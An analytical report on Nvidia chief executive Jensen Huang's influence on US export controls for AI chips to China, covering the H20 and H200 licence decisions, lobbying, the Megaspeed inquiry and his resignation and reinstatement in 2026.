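Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and developed Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps it locate its chips. EconoTimes reports that the expanded programme will cover more than 100,000 data-centre processors. At an assumed $40,000 each, 100,000 processors would cost $4 billion, about three and a half days of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The system may still be useful if Nvidia applies it to the riskiest customers, but Huang conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone.

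The two House chairmen released the transcript of Jensen Huang's interview on December 4 and accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he accepted the need to fight smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips. The chairmen's accusation fits the public evidence better than Warren's charge that he lied, which requires that he knew of diversion when he denied it. Nvidia had a commercial reason not to look hard for diversion, because every confirmed case would strengthen the argument for tighter controls.

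Huang's doubtful statements also tend to favour Nvidia. His claims about smuggling, Chinese factories and the Chinese army made sales to China seem safer or less important than the evidence suggests. If these were random mistakes, some should have made sales look worse. The pattern is evidence of bias, but weaker evidence than it looks, because critics went looking for errors that favoured Nvidia and nobody has checked everything he has said.

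### What senators said about profit

At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said, "Profit will never come before patriotism." He called it deeply disturbing when anyone put money ahead of national security, but he promised to search for the facts and did not claim to have proved that Huang had done so. Hendrix reports that Warren went much further, saying Huang had spent years "boosting the profits of his company" by putting national security at risk. She also accused him of lying to his investors.

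Scott's remarks leave open whether Huang did anything wrong. Warren's charge about investors needs evidence that Huang misled them about something that mattered to Nvidia's value. A lawmaker quoted in Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* said that Huang was not the person to ask for "objective advice" on selling technology to China. This is the most defensible version of the criticism because it rests only on his conflict of interest.

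### The interests of everyone else

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, does not sell chips but agrees with Huang that export controls help China build a rival industry. He compares the controls to America's attempt to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s, which the government gave up under pressure from business and civil society, leaving the internet more secure.

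But Mueller rejects much of the reasoning Huang gives Congress. Huang says America must win the global AI competition, while Mueller says AI development is not a race and AI is not a weapon. Mueller also generally opposes barriers around digital markets, so he would probably have opposed these controls regardless of their effect on Huawei. His support shows that a person can reach Huang's conclusion without Nvidia's money, but it is weaker evidence that Huang's forecast about Huawei is right.

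Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, also thinks the controls endanger America's long-term position. *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* was his fourth interview with Huang. Thompson has a milder financial interest than Nvidia's, since access to chief executives helps sell subscriptions. ChinaTalk complains that Thompson let Huang know how much he agreed with him.

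On the other side, Amodei wrote in July, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Patel quoted him comparing chip sales to Boeing boasting that it had made the casings for nuclear missiles sold to North Korea, a comparison Huang called "lunacy". The policy should hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and make it easier for Anthropic to get Nvidia's scarce chips. Mueller accuses the leading American labs of seeking this sort of protection. Amodei's word therefore warrants as much skepticism as Huang's, but the case for controls can rest on Epoch AI's estimate and the Chinese army's purchase orders instead.

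Few other American companies have publicly joined Amodei in opposing AI chip sales to China, although ChinaTalk reckons that only Nvidia and its rival AMD gain commercially from them. ChinaTalk suggests that some companies may fear Nvidia would punish them when it allocates its chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia does not do this.

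## His influence on the Trump administration

Huang has taken his argument about China directly to President Trump, and more than once the government decided in Nvidia's favour within days of a meeting. It is hard to tell whether he caused those decisions, because he often met Trump when a decision was close, and some of Trump's advisers already shared Huang's view.

### The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

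The administration's first decision went against Huang. In early April 2025, while officials were considering limits on the H20 chip, he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on April 9 that the White House had dropped the idea after the dinner. But that same day, according to a company filing on April 15, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

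A month later he got what he wanted on the AI diffusion rule. Nvidia had attacked the rule as soon as the Biden administration issued it. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. Huang was in Saudi Arabia with Trump that day, announcing a large chip sale to a Saudi company. But Microsoft and Oracle had also objected to the rule, and Trump was undoing much of what Biden had done, so he might well have dropped it without hearing from Huang.

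The reversal on the H20 looks more like Huang's work. He met Trump at the White House on July 10 and made his usual case for letting American companies compete everywhere, according to Quartz. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and Huang told reporters in Beijing, as Fortune (2025) reported. One reason Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave was that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, which is Huang's argument. His other reason, that the United States had made the sales part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China, had little to do with Huang. The government also promised AMD licences for a similar chip, the MI308, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*.

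The administration granted the licences in August in exchange for a share of the revenue from the Chinese sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same rate. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Trump's account is the most direct evidence that Huang changed a decision, though the change only reduced a payment that earlier presidents had not demanded.

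Huang and Trump met again on December 3, 2025, and discussed export controls. Officials were already debating whether to allow H200 sales to China, and Huang told reporters he was unsure China would accept the chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Five days later, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25% paid to the United States, Fortune (2025) reported. He said the deal would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, and that it excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips.

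Trump's announcement did not itself change any regulation. The Commerce Department did that on January 13, 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips as powerful as the H200, and under the new rule it considers each application on its merits. The rule comes with conditions:

- The seller must show that American buyers have enough of the chip and that making more for China won't use up factory capacity they need.
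- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The Chinese buyer must have security procedures to keep the chips from forbidden users.

The testing condition also helped Trump collect his 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States to reach the laboratory, and the government can charge tariffs on imports. Trump imposed that tariff by proclamation the next day.

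When Trump added Huang to his delegation to Beijing at the last minute in May 2026, Nvidia still had not sold a single H200 under the new policy, Semafor reported at the time. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, The National (2026) reported, citing Reuters. The National also says that Nvidia wanted to be free of the export rules altogether, which would mean Huang got far less than he asked for.

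Huang also failed to get permission to sell Blackwell chips, at least at first. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, talked Trump out of discussing the chips with Xi Jinping in October 2025, and Trump said soon afterwards that only American customers should have the most advanced chips. Trump may care less about that limit now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* that he played down the restrictions on December 1, 2026, while defending Huang.

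### Lobbying and the bills Nvidia fought

For a company of its size, Nvidia used to spend very little on lobbying. It reported $640,000 of federal lobbying for 2024, then several times as much for 2025. These disclosures leave out most of what critics worry about, such as Huang's own conversations with the president, and they also leave out gifts. *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, about 39 times its reported lobbying for 2024. Nobody has shown that Nvidia received anything in return.

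Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act harder than any other bill in 2025. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, since its foreign sales took nothing away from American customers. Amazon and Microsoft, two of its largest customers, reportedly supported the bill. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text in December 2025. Huang told reporters that this was wise and that the GAIN AI Act would have done even more harm than the AI diffusion rule.

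This is awkward for him, because a year later he told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first. He could say he supports the principle but thinks a law would be clumsy, and the bill would have added paperwork to harmless sales. But if Nvidia already serves American customers first, as it says, the law should have been only a small burden, so Huang seems to prefer a promise that Nvidia can interpret for itself.

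He also spoke against state AI laws on the same trip to Washington, saying that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Eight days later, Trump signed an executive order against such laws. Many AI developers and investors had asked for the same thing, so Huang's part in the order was probably small. He was still giving policymakers similar advice in July 2026.

### Influence or agreement

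Huang's meetings with Trump in July, August and December 2025 each came less than a week before a decision in Nvidia's favour. The timing is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a chief executive goes to see the president when officials are about to decide something. A meeting would therefore often come just before a decision even if it made no difference. The dinner in April also came less than a week before a decision, but that decision went against Nvidia.

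Some officials already wanted what Huang wanted. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, argued publicly that cutting countries off from American chips would send them to Huawei, and thought fears of smuggling were exaggerated. With Sacks in the White House, Trump would have heard a similar case even if Huang had not made it himself. But Sacks and Huang also talked to each other, so Huang may be partly responsible for Sacks's views.

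Trump seems to have been easier to persuade, because he had few fixed opinions about Nvidia. In July 2025 he said that he had once thought of breaking up the company, before he knew much about it. By September 2026, *The Trump-Jensen speakerphone diplomacy* (Chen, 2026) described their relationship as having moved from friction over policy to "strategic alignment". Huang did not win over all of Congress. Fortune (2025) reported that John Kennedy skipped Huang's meeting with Republican senators in December 2025, and that Mike Rounds told reporters afterwards that Nvidia would love to compete in China again but recognised that export controls mattered.

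Barber suggests comparing how officials treated Nvidia and other companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Judging by the published decisions, Nvidia got no special deal. AMD received its licences at the same time and at the same price, and the January rule covers any chip below its performance limits, whoever makes it. This counts against the idea that Trump was doing Huang a personal favour, but Huang could still have persuaded him, since AMD would have benefited from that too.

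Huang probably affected the timing and terms of these decisions more than their direction. He had allies inside the government, and Trump wanted to trade chips for magnets and revenue. Huang lost when senior officials firmly opposed him, as they did on Blackwell in 2025.

### The resignation and return

On November 8, 2026, Nvidia's board opened an investigation into Huang after reports that he had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Huang has acknowledged the relationship but denies sharing confidential information. Beijing denies that she was a spy, and no charges against either of them are public.

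Trump called Huang on November 10 and urged him to fight for his job, Barber writes, citing The New York Times. Huang resigned anyway two days later. A group of his supporters then lobbied Trump to bring him back, working from what CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026) calls a war room. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board, according to Stanciuc's *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (2026). Trump said the Justice Department had "exonerated" Huang. The board relied on the White House's assurance and reinstated him on November 23, before its own investigation had finished.

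This gives critics a new concern, which is Trump's influence on Huang. A chief executive who owes his job partly to the president will find it harder to refuse him, for instance if Trump asks for a larger share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

During the 11 days that Huang was gone, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Several congressional committees were investigating Nvidia at the time, and the sales were a tiny part of its business, so even a company that cared only about money might have stopped them to calm Congress. The halt therefore may not mean that Huang had been the person keeping the Chinese business going.

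The affair also changed how some critics explained Huang's views. In *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that, with billions of dollars at stake, "run-of-the-mill self-interest" used to explain his advocacy easily, but that this explanation had become "a lot murkier". Her point is understandable, because once officials suspect that someone close to Huang was working for China, his listeners have to consider a second motive. That motive is more worrying because no one can gauge its strength from Nvidia's accounts.

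Huang's advocacy is poor evidence of a second motive beyond business. Nvidia's financial interest would lead its chief executive to argue for selling chips to China anyway, and AMD, which has the same kind of interest, also sought licences. To show a second motive, critics would need a case in which Huang helped China or Megaspeed at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 is evidence against such a motive, although it is disputed how much Huang had to do with it.

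Officials briefed Trump about the relationship in October 2025, according to unnamed sources cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). If that is true, he approved the H200 about two months after that briefing. Rubio reportedly briefed him again on the way to Beijing in May 2026. Asked whether he knew at that point, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then."

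### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible violations of export controls. This account comes from a joint statement that Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) issued on November 17. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

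The New York Times had published a more complicated account eight days earlier. In August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the Commerce agents on the Megaspeed case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official who reports to Lutnick, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly. Later that year the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. Commerce says it followed the rules throughout. The two departments said their joint statement was meant to correct inaccurate reports, but it did not mention the email or the pause.

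The email is better evidence that Nvidia had unusual access to Kessler than that it controlled the result of the investigation. The Times's sources, in a long extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), say that companies' representatives sometimes talk to agents about a case, and that these agents were alarmed by the use of their boss's name. Officials feared that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had tainted the case, so they moved it to criminal prosecutors, which was no obvious favour to Megaspeed. What Kessler and Nvidia had discussed beforehand is still unclear.

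The government was slow in other ways too. Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". By November 17, 2026, at least 22 months after opening its inquiry, Commerce had still not put Megaspeed on its Entity List (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Foreign companies on the list need a licence to receive certain American goods. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had pushed for the listing, said that "Commerce has the pen", and Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Commerce has since added Megaspeed to the list. The company denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

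Nvidia would have lost few sales from an earlier listing, since it had already stopped supplying Megaspeed. But just as Huang was asking for permission to sell the H200, the public would have learned that the government suspected a large Nvidia customer. Nvidia therefore had some reason to welcome the delay, though no public evidence shows that it asked for one.

Todd Blanche, the attorney general, says the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang committed a crime. But three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the department had not formally investigated Huang before Trump declared him exonerated, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). If nobody had looked closely, prosecutors would probably have no evidence whether or not he was guilty. Blanche was more careful than Trump. He said on December 6 that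 the investigations concerned companies such as Megaspeed, not Nvidia, but that he would charge anyone at Nvidia, including its chief executive, if prosecutors found they had committed a crime (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

Huang and Teter have since contradicted each other in sworn testimony. Huang told the House committees on December 1 that he learned of the block on sales to Megaspeed only "quite a bit later". Teter testified the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). One of them may simply have misremembered. If Teter is right, Huang knew by the summer of 2025 that his lawyers distrusted a customer. But Huang's statement that there was no evidence of diversion came that May, before the block, so Teter's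 account does not show that he was lying then.

### What Congress is considering

Congress has turned to the officials who were supposed to enforce the controls. Lutnick had promised to testify to the Senate Banking Committee but backed out by December 1, and its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, raised the possibility of a subpoena (Bragg, 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*). On December 3 the committee authorised one in case he fails to appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). He is now due to testify on December 17.

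Senators want Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain why the blacklisting took so long and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at the Commerce Department (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*). Other lawmakers have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick, withholding money from his department or removing him from office. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in him. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax-writing committees have opened their own inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia.

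The House chairmen who questioned Huang, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, have called on Congress to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.
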